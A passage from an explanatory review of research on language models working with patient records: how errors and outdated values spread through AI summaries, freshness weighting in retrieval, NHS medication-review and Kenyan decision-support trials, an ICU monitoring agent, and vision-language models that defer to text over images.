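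Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested the next step, in which a second model reads the error. They focused on a subtle error, where a model lists a diagnosis as possible although the record gives no reason to suspect it. For example, a doctor might write that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, solely to reassure a patient who keeps asking. A model could then report that doctors are still considering a recurrence.

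The experiment used records from 300 hospital stays and worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record.
2. A model reworded a passage in one of the notes without changing its meaning. This version was the control.
3. The model then added the diagnosis to the reworded passage as an unconfirmed possibility.
4. A second model read the whole record with each version of the passage and wrote two summaries of the hospital stay.
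5. Another model checked whether the diagnosis appeared in each summary.

The researchers counted an error as passed on only if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in that of the control. The main model passed on 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility instead of stating it as fact, and the usual quality scores for summaries did not change noticeably.

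A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and considered only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. The model had repeated seven of these, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an error can still affect a patient even when the model hedges it.

In the same study, when accurate-looking AI summaries of earlier notes made up half the record, the next model's summary scored almost half a point lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when the record contained the same amount of copied human text. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci call the effect modest, at about half the normal variation between two runs. Having a model reword human notes had no effect, so the problem came from the AI summaries' content, not their style.

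This is good evidence that the loop can occur, but it doesn't show how often. The records date from before hospitals used language models, the researchers added the errors deliberately, and they tested only one round of copying. Hospitals could measure the real rate if they labeled AI-written text when filing it. The labels would also let later software treat that text with more caution.

### Showing dates and removing old values

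The most obvious protection against an outdated value is to show its date and source. In the woman's case, a doctor who saw "creatinine 0.8, measured 14 months ago" beside the dose would probably order a new test.

Retrieval software needs the dates as well, because similarity of meaning does not separate old facts from current ones. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) illustrates this with a cancer patient who has changed treatment. The old and new treatments match a question about the patient's current status equally well, with similarity scores of 0.8 each. The proposed solution multiplies the similarity by a measure of freshness:

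freshness = e^(−(age/τ)^κ)

Here τ is the fact's shelf life and κ sets how sharply its freshness drops. If creatinine has a shelf life of 30 days and κ is 1, a result from three days ago would score 0.90, one from 90 days ago would score 0.05, and one from a year ago would score practically zero. Facts that stay relevant, such as a gene mutation in a tumor sample or a past reaction to heparin, need a much longer shelf life.

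Withholding old values from the model may also help. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested this outside medicine, with 130 questions about values that had changed.

| Material given to the model | Correct | Answered with the old value |
|---|---|---|
| Current value only | 95.4% | 0.8% |
| "Was A; is now B" | 84.6% | 14.6% |

The model made far more mistakes when it received both values, even though the text stated which was current. But a doctor sometimes needs the old value. A rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 1.6 means the woman's kidneys are working much worse, so her doctor needs to find the cause as well as lower the dose. A sensible design would give the model only the latest result when it calculates a dose and the full series when someone asks about a trend.

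Software can do this easily with coded laboratory results, but notes are harder. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that replaces old facts with new ones and almost eliminated outdated answers on tidy test sentences. On messier text, its success in extracting the facts fell from about 97% to 44%. Clinical notes, with their abbreviations and half-sentences, are probably closer to the messy text.

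Summaries are a particular risk because they can remain in use after the facts in them have changed. In another test in *When Old Facts Return*, a model that received only an outdated summary got none of 40 questions right. With the current source material, it got 97.5% right. This is a good reason to build each new summary from the original entries rather than from the previous summary.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in three Taiwanese hospitals that drafts nurses' handover notes, taking laboratory results directly from the laboratory system and operation details from the operating room system. It uses vital signs only from the past eight hours and laboratory results only from the past 48. The model is instructed to state when no recent operations or scans are available. The published laboratory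 prompt has no such instruction, so a patient with no recent creatinine test could have a blank where the result should be. The study measured how much time the tool saved, but not whether these limits prevented errors.

To remove copied text, Cahoon and colleagues use information that many hospitals already store about which notes and templates a passage came from. Their software deletes template text and keeps a repeated passage only in the note where it first appeared. It shortened the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47%, with almost no change in how accurately models extracted facts. The aim was to save money, and the results don't show that models made fewer mistakes with old information.

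### Asking the patient, or declining to answer

Patients can supply facts that no record contains. In the Dutch study, about a third of the mismatches were medicines that only the patient mentioned. Before calculating the woman's dose, a model could prompt her doctor to ask whether she takes anything for pain and whether another hospital has tested her kidneys.

Many false penicillin allergy labels presumably began with something a patient or parent told a doctor, so asking "Are you allergic to penicillin?" would often produce the same wrong answer. Asking what actually happened is more useful. Staff at the veterans' hospital removed 26 of the 53 labels without a test dose, and in *PEN-DEL* the patient's history was enough for 10 of 24. The remaining patients needed a test.

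If nobody can supply a missing value, the model should decline to give a dose, but models do not do this reliably. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a general test with incomplete requests, in which 41.1% of the time models assumed the missing facts without saying so and answered.

Letting a model ask for more information or decline to diagnose only partly solves the problem. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave models 200 versions of cases with varying amounts of evidence and let them diagnose, request more information or refer the case to a clinician. For Qwen, the model they analyzed most closely, being able to ask or refer prevented some wrong diagnoses but also blocked some correct ones. Extra information made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis, but its effect on accuracy was less clear.

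Declining to answer whenever something is missing would also be a mistake. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can identify when incomplete data are enough for a judgment. If the woman had a heparin reaction last month, the label rules out enoxaparin whatever her creatinine is, so a model that refused to answer without a kidney test would withhold a useful warning. If she has no such history, the dose depends on her kidney function and the model should request a new result. A fixed rule, such as refusing to calculate a dose from a creatinine more than a few days old, would be easier to test than the model's own judgment.

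### Errors that a model can expose

People who favor broad access can reply that clinicians work from the same faulty records and rarely have time to read them in full. A model that reads the whole record could detect a conflict between a note and a laboratory result. ChatEHR did something similar when it found the outside cancer diagnosis that the pathologists didn't have.

The best test of this idea is by Kwon and colleagues, who built a system to check notes against structured data. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more lenient scoring, it correctly classified 73% to 80% of the details, depending on the type of note. An older system using the same model correctly classified 28% to 49%. The most common mistake was stopping the search before finding enough evidence.

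The new system is probably too inaccurate for live alerts. About 28% of its verdicts were wrong or concerned details that the annotators had not marked. An average note would produce more than 20 such verdicts, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A newer model might do much better, and a hospital could begin with the few conflicts that matter most, such as those involving allergies, kidney function and blood thinners.

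Fixed rules can also catch errors that a model overlooks. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that used patient records. The test's original grader accepted all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Model judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full record caught 97% of the planted errors. The judges had the most difficulty detecting wrongly reported clinical values. The study tested agents' errors rather than errors in the records, but the same combination could check whether the record contains a recent creatinine result before anyone relies on a dose.

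All of these methods work only if the data contain some sign of the error. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) states that models cannot reliably identify notes that describe care nobody gave. If the woman's record contained a letter about her failing kidneys, a model could flag the conflict with the creatinine of 0.8. With only the old result in the record, her doctor would need a new blood test to discover the problem.

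## Whether patient data leads to better clinical advice

Reporting what a record contains is a different task from advising what to do about it. A model could correctly report every relevant fact about the woman with the leg clot and still recommend the wrong next step.

ChatEHR's prompt limits it to the first task, so Stanford's results provide little evidence about the second. Other researchers have tested models that give advice. How well those models appear to perform depends on whether a study measures how helpful clinicians find the answers, expert approval of the plan, or patient recovery.

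### The same questions with and without the record

To isolate the effect of patient data, researchers can ask a model the same question with and without it. A Google team, Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, did this with 2,257 health questions based on web searches, chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their care teams. They paired each question with a plausible de-identified record, and Gemini 3.0 Flash answered it in three versions:

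- without the record
- with a basic summary of the patient's demographics, conditions and medicines
- with the full record, including clinical notes that averaged over 10,000 words.

Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Clinicians' average rating | No record | Basic summary | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
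| Clear next steps | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Agreement with medical consensus | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Patient data made the answers much more helpful, but clinicians found no significant difference in safety or accuracy. The answers without a record already scored high on both, which left little room for improvement, and 95 questions are too few to detect a change in rare, dangerous errors. The clinicians could probably also tell which answers used the record, which may have influenced their ratings. Stinard's comparison on hospital records also showed a larger gain in helpfulness than in safety.

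One question was what a fast heart rate means. Without the patient's record, the model explained the possible causes in general terms. When given the record, it pointed out that her fast heart rate was persistent and might help explain her other symptoms, including weight loss and chronic fatigue.

Clinicians rated the full record no higher than the basic summary, although Google's automated rater preferred the full record. Many of the questions tested were general, such as one about the common signs of syphilis, so the clinicians' ratings may not hold for questions that clinicians ask. Answering a question about the woman's enoxaparin dose, for example, requires her creatinine value and information about the catheter, and a list of conditions and medicines would contain neither. Hospitals could send models far less data if the basic summary also worked as well for clinicians' questions.

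The extra data also led to more confusion about time. The automated rater flagged such errors in 5.7% of answers based on the full record and 2.8% of those based on the summary. In one case, a patient asked about care after a skin biopsy, and the model based its answer on a biopsy from three years earlier. But in response to a question about mammogram results, the model with the summary invented them, while the model with the full record reported that they were missing.

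A record can also narrow a model's advice too much. When asked about treating skin redness, the model gave an answer that covered only causes related to conditions in the patient's summary. Clinicians judged the answer potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not explicitly tell the patient to see a doctor.

*ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to find the relevant facts itself. It took 1,500 decisions from the records of 976 pregnancies at a Chinese hospital and based the correct answers on textbooks and guidelines. Seventeen models answered each multiple-choice question with only the relevant evidence, with all records from the same day, and with the full history up to that day, which averaged about 31,000 tokens.

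Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct when it received only the evidence. Its score fell to 67.1% with the same-day records and 68.7% with the full history, so months of additional history added only 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy also dropped as histories got longer, and models that got one decision wrong for a patient were more likely to get the next one wrong.

Much of the problem lies in reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was wrong 31.3% of the time with the full history and 20.9% of the time with exactly the right facts, so perfect retrieval would have removed only about a third of its errors. The test used smaller, cheaper models, and the strongest current ones would probably do better at both retrieval and reasoning. Xiang and colleagues also found that having agents actively search the record for evidence worked better than other ways of using it, which is a reason to reconsider giving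 a model the whole record when the question calls for a decision.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had a model recommend changes to real patients' medicines. They drew on the coded records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. Their main model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for others to run on their own computers. It received each patient's history in date order and had no access to a drug reference or guidelines.

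The researchers selected 300 patients. A hundred met a standard indicator of unsafe prescribing, such as taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller while having a stomach ulcer. Another hundred were similarly complex but met no indicator. The last hundred also met no indicator, and the model had flagged half of them as needing a change. The team removed 23 patients with poor data. A clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed the remaining 277 records and judged the model's answer for each at three levels.

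| Level | Question | Patients assessed | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the model flag a patient who had a problem? | 206 | 206 (100%) |
| 2 | Did it identify all the problems correctly? | 206 | 121 (58.7%) |
| 3 | Did it propose the right action? | 121 who passed level 2 | 71 (58.7%) |

The two 58.7% figures match by coincidence. The other 71 patients had no problem that needed a change, and the model correctly left 59 of them alone, a specificity of 83.1%. The share of patients for whom it got everything right was therefore:

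(71 + 59) / 277 = 46.9%

The model's answer was fully right for only 71 of the 206 patients who had a problem (34.5%). Many of its other answers were partly right. It identified at least one real problem in every patient who had one, and only four of the 121 actions assessed at level 3 were completely wrong. The model could therefore help a pharmacist decide whose medicines to review first, but someone would need to check its recommendations before they could be carried out safely.

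Normand and colleagues needed a human reviewer because the codes could not identify which patients needed a medication change. In past medication reviews, 30.8% of medicines changed within three months when the code indicated a problem, and 30.2% when it indicated none. The standard safety indicators were also unreliable as a reference standard. The reviewer disagreed with them in 22 of 73 cases, although 20 of those 22 patients had some other problem.

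The reviewer saw the model's answer while assessing each patient, which probably made agreement more likely. When the researchers reran the model on patients it had judged safe, it judged them safe again only 62.9% of the time. From such repeat runs, they calculated that the model would agree with the reviewer on which patients had a problem 87.8% of the time, but the recorded agreement was 95.7%. They treat the gap as a minimum estimate of the model's influence on the reviewer. The perfect score at level 1 is therefore less certain than it looks, because a reviewer who hadn't seen the model's answers might have found problems in patients it had judged safe.

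### Why the recommendations failed

The researchers sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, into five kinds.

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too much confidence in uncertain information | 51 | Advised a woman with heart failure to stop verapamil at once, without finding out why she took it |
| Applying a guideline without considering the patient | 49 | Advised restarting every heart medicine withdrawn from a frail 80-year-old woman, although stopping them was appropriate near the end of life |
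| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Treated 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplicate, although the patient needed both for a 3.75 mg dose |
| Factual errors | 25 | Stated that Monomil XL, a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, contains clopidogrel |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Advised a woman to stop her contraceptive pill before discussing an alternative |

Factual errors accounted for 25 of the failures. The other four kinds accounted for 153, and Normand and colleagues attribute these to poor use of context. They conclude that giving models more medical knowledge would not prevent most of the failures.

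That conclusion is plausible, but the ratio depends on how the cases were sorted. One case counted as applying a threshold too rigidly involved a 68-year-old man taking apixaban, another blood thinner. The model suggested reducing his dose because his creatinine was 135 µmol/L, but the guideline calls for a lower dose only if such a patient is also about 80 or older or weighs about 60 kg or less. The model may have lacked the full rule, which would make this a factual error that a drug reference could fix.

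The prompt may have caused some of the overconfidence. It required specific, decisive actions, ruled out vague suggestions, and included "Stop verapamil immediately" in an example of a correct answer. The only failure rated as potentially severe was the advice to stop verapamil immediately, though this doesn't prove the model copied the example. The same model might do better with instructions that allowed it to ask for more information. However, the prompt also included a warning that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and an instruction to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and the model still made mistakes on both points.

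The lack of free text probably made the model somewhat less accurate. Notes and letters could have explained why the woman took verapamil, what a frail patient wanted from treatment, or which medicines came from a hospital. A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin in her record, and the model urged her doctors to start it. But the reviewer, working from the same data, realized that she must already be getting insulin elsewhere, since people with type 1 diabetes need it to live.

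The data still contained a few short comments on prescriptions, but the model did not always use them. According to one comment, a 95-year-old man was taking ramipril only until quinapril came back into stock. The model still warned that he was taking both. Full notes would give a model more information, but this case suggests they would not prevent every such error. The researchers could not test the model with notes, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

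Most of the failures would have done little damage. A clinician estimated what would happen if someone followed each recommendation without checking it:

- no harm in 48.3% of cases
- mild harm in 43.5%
- moderate harm in 7.5%, meaning extra treatment or permanent harm
- potentially severe harm in the single verapamil case.

None of the failures seemed likely to cause death, but these ratings come from reviews of long-term medicines, where there is often time to correct a mistake. A similar failure rate would be much more dangerous in a hospital, where a wrong dose of enoxaparin for a patient with an epidural catheter could cause paralysis before anyone noticed the error.

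The model also performed worst for the patients who most need a review. Its average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

The researchers compared several models with an automated score based on the reviewer's judgments. The main model scored 0.459 at its medium reasoning setting. It scored slightly lower at the low setting, where it missed more problems, and at the high setting, where it raised more false alarms. A smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.334. Google's MedGemma, which is adapted for medicine, scored 0.239, and the general-purpose model it is based on scored 0.196.

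This comparison probably favors gpt-oss-120b, because that model generated the answer key from the reviewer's comments on its own answers. Another model would lose points for finding a real problem that both the reviewer and gpt-oss-120b had missed.

### Kidney doses, interactions and allergies

Advice about medicines often depends on combining two entries in the record, as with the woman's creatinine and her catheter. In the Google comparison, a patient with symptoms of bronchitis had a history of blood clots and was taking a combined contraceptive pill. The model reported both facts correctly and gave them as reasons to see a doctor, but it did not connect them and point out that someone with a history of clots might need to stop taking that pill. Clinicians considered this an important omission.

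The model in the NHS study also made the opposite mistake. It warned of muscle damage from a low dose of atorvastatin taken with amlodipine, although the interaction matters only with simvastatin or high doses of atorvastatin. It overestimated the kidney risk of an anti-inflammatory gel because it treated a drug rubbed into the skin like one taken by mouth. In a patient with diabetes and poor kidney function, it advised stopping metformin without suggesting a replacement, although the patient's blood sugar was already too high.

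Ordinary software is better suited than a language model to catching some of these errors. A program can check age, weight and creatinine against the apixaban rule and get the same answer every time, provided the three values are current. A model is more useful for finding out why the patient takes the drug and what should replace it.

Models have improved at answering medication questions. In an early comparison that *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* cites, ChatGPT-3.5 agreed with a standard drug reference on 64.5% of questions about nonprescription medicines and supplements for people with kidney disease, and ChatGPT-4 on 81.4%. More recently, the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging* found that models did well on common drug interactions but failed on rare ones and on guidelines issued after their training. Supplying the current drug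 label with the question would address the problem of newer guidelines.

Combining a model with a clinician looks more promising than relying on either. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines medication safety in 16 clinical specialties. According to *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Ong's team found that a model and a physician together detected significantly more medication errors than either did alone.

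There is less evidence on allergies. The NHS prompt included an instruction to check for them, but Normand and colleagues do not report the allergy results separately. Testing allergy advice would also require establishing which recorded allergies are real, because many penicillin allergy labels are wrong.

### AI Consult in Kenya

The largest tests of whether such advice changes care come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi and neighboring Kiambu. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its record software to catch their errors during the visit. It works as follows:

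1. The clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, test orders, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on.
2. The software sends everything the clinician has entered for that visit to GPT-4o, without the patient's identity. The prompt adds a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good responses.
3. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is advice that the clinician can choose to open, and red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge.
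4. The clinician changes the entry or leaves it. A change triggers a new check.

The tool therefore works from the facts of the current visit and does not have to search years of notes. An earlier version ran only when the clinician pressed a button, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of the 1,469 visits reviewed.

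*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the automatic version over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. Physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

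Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. The study's figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

Some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to document visits more completely and the raters saw only the notes. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

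The tool had a much smaller effect before Penda began promoting it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by about 4%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A hospital that installed similar software without this coaching and feedback should expect a smaller effect.

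Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for this follow-up.

A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured patients' outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had an adverse event.

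| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analyzed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial could not establish a benefit or rule one out. The trial was large enough to detect a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller improvement.

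The trial confirmed that the tool improved what clinicians wrote. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult, and diagnoses were also better. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients received the right antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost four cents.

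The effect on patients may have been small partly because clinicians often did not follow the advice in full. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and considered 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The tool also had little room to improve outcomes, since about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure whether or not their clinician had it.

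### Newer models and an intensive-care agent

Both Kenyan studies of the automatic tool used GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. Normand and colleagues cite results from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, on which GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's later model o3 scored 60%. AI Consult would probably give better advice with a current model, and Penda designed it so that the model is easy to replace. But a better model would not by itself make clinicians act on more of the alerts.

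*A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes ICUGuardian, a system of agents for intensive care built with newer models. Every hour, it checks a patient's new data and decides whether to alert the staff. Separate agents plan what to monitor, update the patient's history, propose alerts, write summaries and answer questions. They share a memory of the patient's course and earlier alerts, and a fixed program blocks repeated warnings about the same problem.

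The researchers replayed the records of past patients from three US databases, covering 7,742 hourly decisions. For each decision, the system could use only what had been recorded by that hour. They compared the system with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, each working as a single agent with similar tools and only basic note storage.

| System | Treatments anticipated | Alerts for treatments |
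|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 alone | 41.0% | 876 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 54.1% | About 480 |
| ICUGuardian, using Qwen3.5 | 78.7% | 271 |

The treatments were serious, such as starting a ventilator or drugs to raise blood pressure, and there were only 61 of them. The differences were even larger for deterioration involving several measurements or organs. ICUGuardian detected 71.4% of these events, while the single agents detected between 5.7% and 22.3%, even though they had calculators for the standard scores. Keeping notes was optional for the single agents, and without notes they had to work out the patient's course again every hour. Newer models evidently still have trouble following a patient over time, and a well-designed memory can make up for much of that.

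A simple alarm rule did almost as well as ICUGuardian on this kind of deterioration, detecting 69.7% of the events with a 12-hour pause between repeat alerts. However, it produced 5.9 alerts for every event detected, compared with 2.6 for ICUGuardian. ICUGuardian's lower number of alerts is a real improvement for a ward where staff already hear too many alarms, but a smaller improvement than the comparison with other language models suggests.

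Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 46 of ICUGuardian's alerts and judged the timing acceptable in 82.6% of their assessments. The alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before the treatment. The physicians also asked the system 207 questions of their own and found 93.7% of the answers usable. On a separate set of 1,020 questions, 7.6% of its answers contained a critical error, a major omission or unsafe reasoning, compared with 16.9% for GPT-5.5 alone.

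In the treatment test, an alert counted as correct if doctors later started the treatment it predicted. A high score therefore means the system anticipated what doctors would do. It doesn't show that the doctors were unaware of the problem when the alert came, or that starting a ventilator almost five hours earlier would have helped the patient. Hospitals could find out only by giving the alerts to staff caring for some patients and not others, and comparing how the patients fared.

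## Combining images with the record

The systems described above read only text. A vision-language model also accepts images. As Kalpélbé, Adaambiik and Peng explain in *Vision Language Models in Medicine* (2025), an image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers. In many designs, a connecting layer then converts these into a form the language model can process together with words. *ModaLens* (Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues, 2026), an experiment discussed below, used Google's medical model MedGemma-27B, which represents each X-ray with 256 tokens, about as many as a 200-word report would take.

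A model often cannot answer a bedside question from a photograph alone. Suppose a nurse photographs the bed of the woman with the leg clot and asks a model whether the patient can have her enoxaparin. The photograph might show a pump and a thin line running behind her back. It may not show which drug is in the pump or whether the line ends in a vein or near her spine, and it cannot show her creatinine or an old reaction to heparin. Those facts are in the record. But if someone removed a catheter this morning without charting it, the photograph could reveal that the record is out of date.

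### Questions about hospital scenes

*ERVQA* (Ray, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of bedside questions, the kind a doctor might ask on entering the room. The researchers collected 367 pictures of patients, staff and equipment from the web. Medical experts wrote 325 questions with answers and corrected another 772 that GPT-4V had drafted. Reworded versions brought the total to 4,355. The researchers used no patient records, so the answers had to come from the picture and general medical knowledge.

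The experts then reviewed 372 answers from an OpenAI model and a Google model and sorted the errors into eight types.

| Type of error | Example from the test |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Doubted that anyone was monitoring a patient because no monitor was in view |
| Medical fact | Described an intravenous line that was not there |
| Perception | Overlooked a worker's face shield |
| Coherence | Added an unrelated remark about a mask to an answer about an oxygen cylinder |
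| Relevance | Mentioned an intravenous line when asked about oxygen |
| Language | Made a grammatical mistake |
| Hallucination | Added that staff were examining the patient for injuries |
| Confidence | Attached needless warnings to a clear reading of a syringe pump |

Errors of reasoning, perception and relevance were the most common, and each affected more than a quarter of the answers. The hallucination in the table came from an answer about whether a patient had shown signs of consciousness. The model replied that the patient appeared unresponsive, but that confirming this would require direct observation or medical records. That part was sensible, and the experts objected only to the examination the model had invented.

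Some of the reference answers were guesses. One answer was that a patient was critical, based on the presence of several staff, but a reviewer pointed out that this was not enough to tell. A model with access to the record could check the patient's condition.

The models in *ERVQA* are long out of date. A more recent test, *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026), used video from Stanford's intensive care rooms, linked to the patients' records. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was 84.8% accurate at identifying 15 kinds of action, such as a clinician touching the patient, in one-minute clips. However, always giving the most common answer would have scored 77.7%, and the model missed 39% of the actions that took place.

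The researchers also wrote 144 multiple-choice questions about two patients' stays. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 76.9% correctly when it could search both the video and the record, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The next table gives averages for three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| What the models could search | Questions about the record | Questions needing both | All questions |
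|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 25.1% | 27.5% | 37.0% |
| Record only | 96.4% | 60.0% | 49.3% |
| Both, with summaries of the video | 96.9% | 56.7% | 65.3% |

Models did clearly better overall with access to both the images and the record, mainly because some questions depended on the images and others on the record. The published averages imply that only eight of the 144 questions needed both, so the test provides little evidence about how well models combine the two.

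A correct answer about an image also doesn't prove that the model used the relevant part of it. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) digitally removed growths and other abnormalities from scans and colonoscopy pictures, then asked models whether the abnormality was there. Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images, but still reported the abnormality on 41% to 62% of the edited ones.

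Some erasures may have left traces. Specialists accepted only 20 of the 36 they reviewed, but even on those 20 the models reported the erased abnormality 43% of the time. The models never reported one on a blank gray image, so they were not answering from the question alone and may have relied on the surrounding anatomy. On another set of images, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon reported between 32% and 42% of the erased abnormalities, so the problem persists in recent models.

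### When text overrides the image

If a model makes limited use of the image, adding text could worsen the problem. The most detailed evidence comes from *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked eight models whether 1,000 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection were normal or abnormal. Half of the X-rays showed one of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, two small versions of MedGemma, and four small general models: Qwen2-VL, LLaVA 1.5, Janus-Pro and Llama 3.2.

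In the first experiment, the researchers replaced either the radiology report or the X-ray with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. They scored every answer against the original diagnosis.

| Model | Matching pair | Wrong report | Wrong X-ray | Report only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
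| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 20% | 78% | 78% | 50% |

These models relied almost entirely on the text. Accuracy was 83% with the correct report and about 17% with a report that pointed the other way, as would be expected from a model that ignored the X-ray. Medical training made little difference, as MedGemma's accuracy fell from 76% to 28%.

Restrepo and colleagues also report that the wrong text reversed between 31% and 66% of correct answers, depending on the model. Those figures look too low. For GPT-5 to drop from 83% to 18%, at least 78% of its correct answers must have changed:

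(83 − 18) / 83 ≈ 78%

The test's design favors the text because software had derived the diagnoses from radiology reports, so the right answer was usually in the report. It is also reasonable to trust a radiologist's report over a model that is right only two-thirds of the time from the image. The main danger is that a report from the wrong patient's chart could go unnoticed. The models had to answer yes or no, so the experiment could not show whether they would otherwise have pointed out the mismatch.

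The second experiment included up to five earlier reports alongside the correct X-ray and report. GPT-5 wrote these earlier reports, which covered a brain scan, an abdominal scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. They were all normal if the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. The third experiment asked the same question in four wordings. The table uses Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, to show how consistent the answers were when the earlier reports were included.

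| Model | Accuracy without earlier reports | Accuracy with them | Agreement across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 84% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 85% | 0.96 |
| MedGemma | 84% | 80% | 0.67 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 79% | 66% | 0.23 |

Irrelevant history and changes in wording were therefore mainly problems for the smaller models. In the setting with swapped images and reports, agreement across wordings was lower for the two leading models, at about 0.75, and only 0.05 for Janus-Pro. A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to protect privacy has more reason to worry about irrelevant history and wording than one that uses a leading commercial model, though both have to worry about wrong reports.

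Even a correct report can make a model rely less on the image. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested MedGemma-27B on 3,199 chest X-rays, with 14 questions about each. They then replaced each X-ray, usually with another of the same patient, and kept the original report. The answer changed in only 4.3% of trials, compared with 20.9% when the model had no report. Many of the replacement X-rays should have led to the same answer, so a low rate is partly expected. But the model would also be less likely to detect a real change since the report.

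### When earlier scans and reports help

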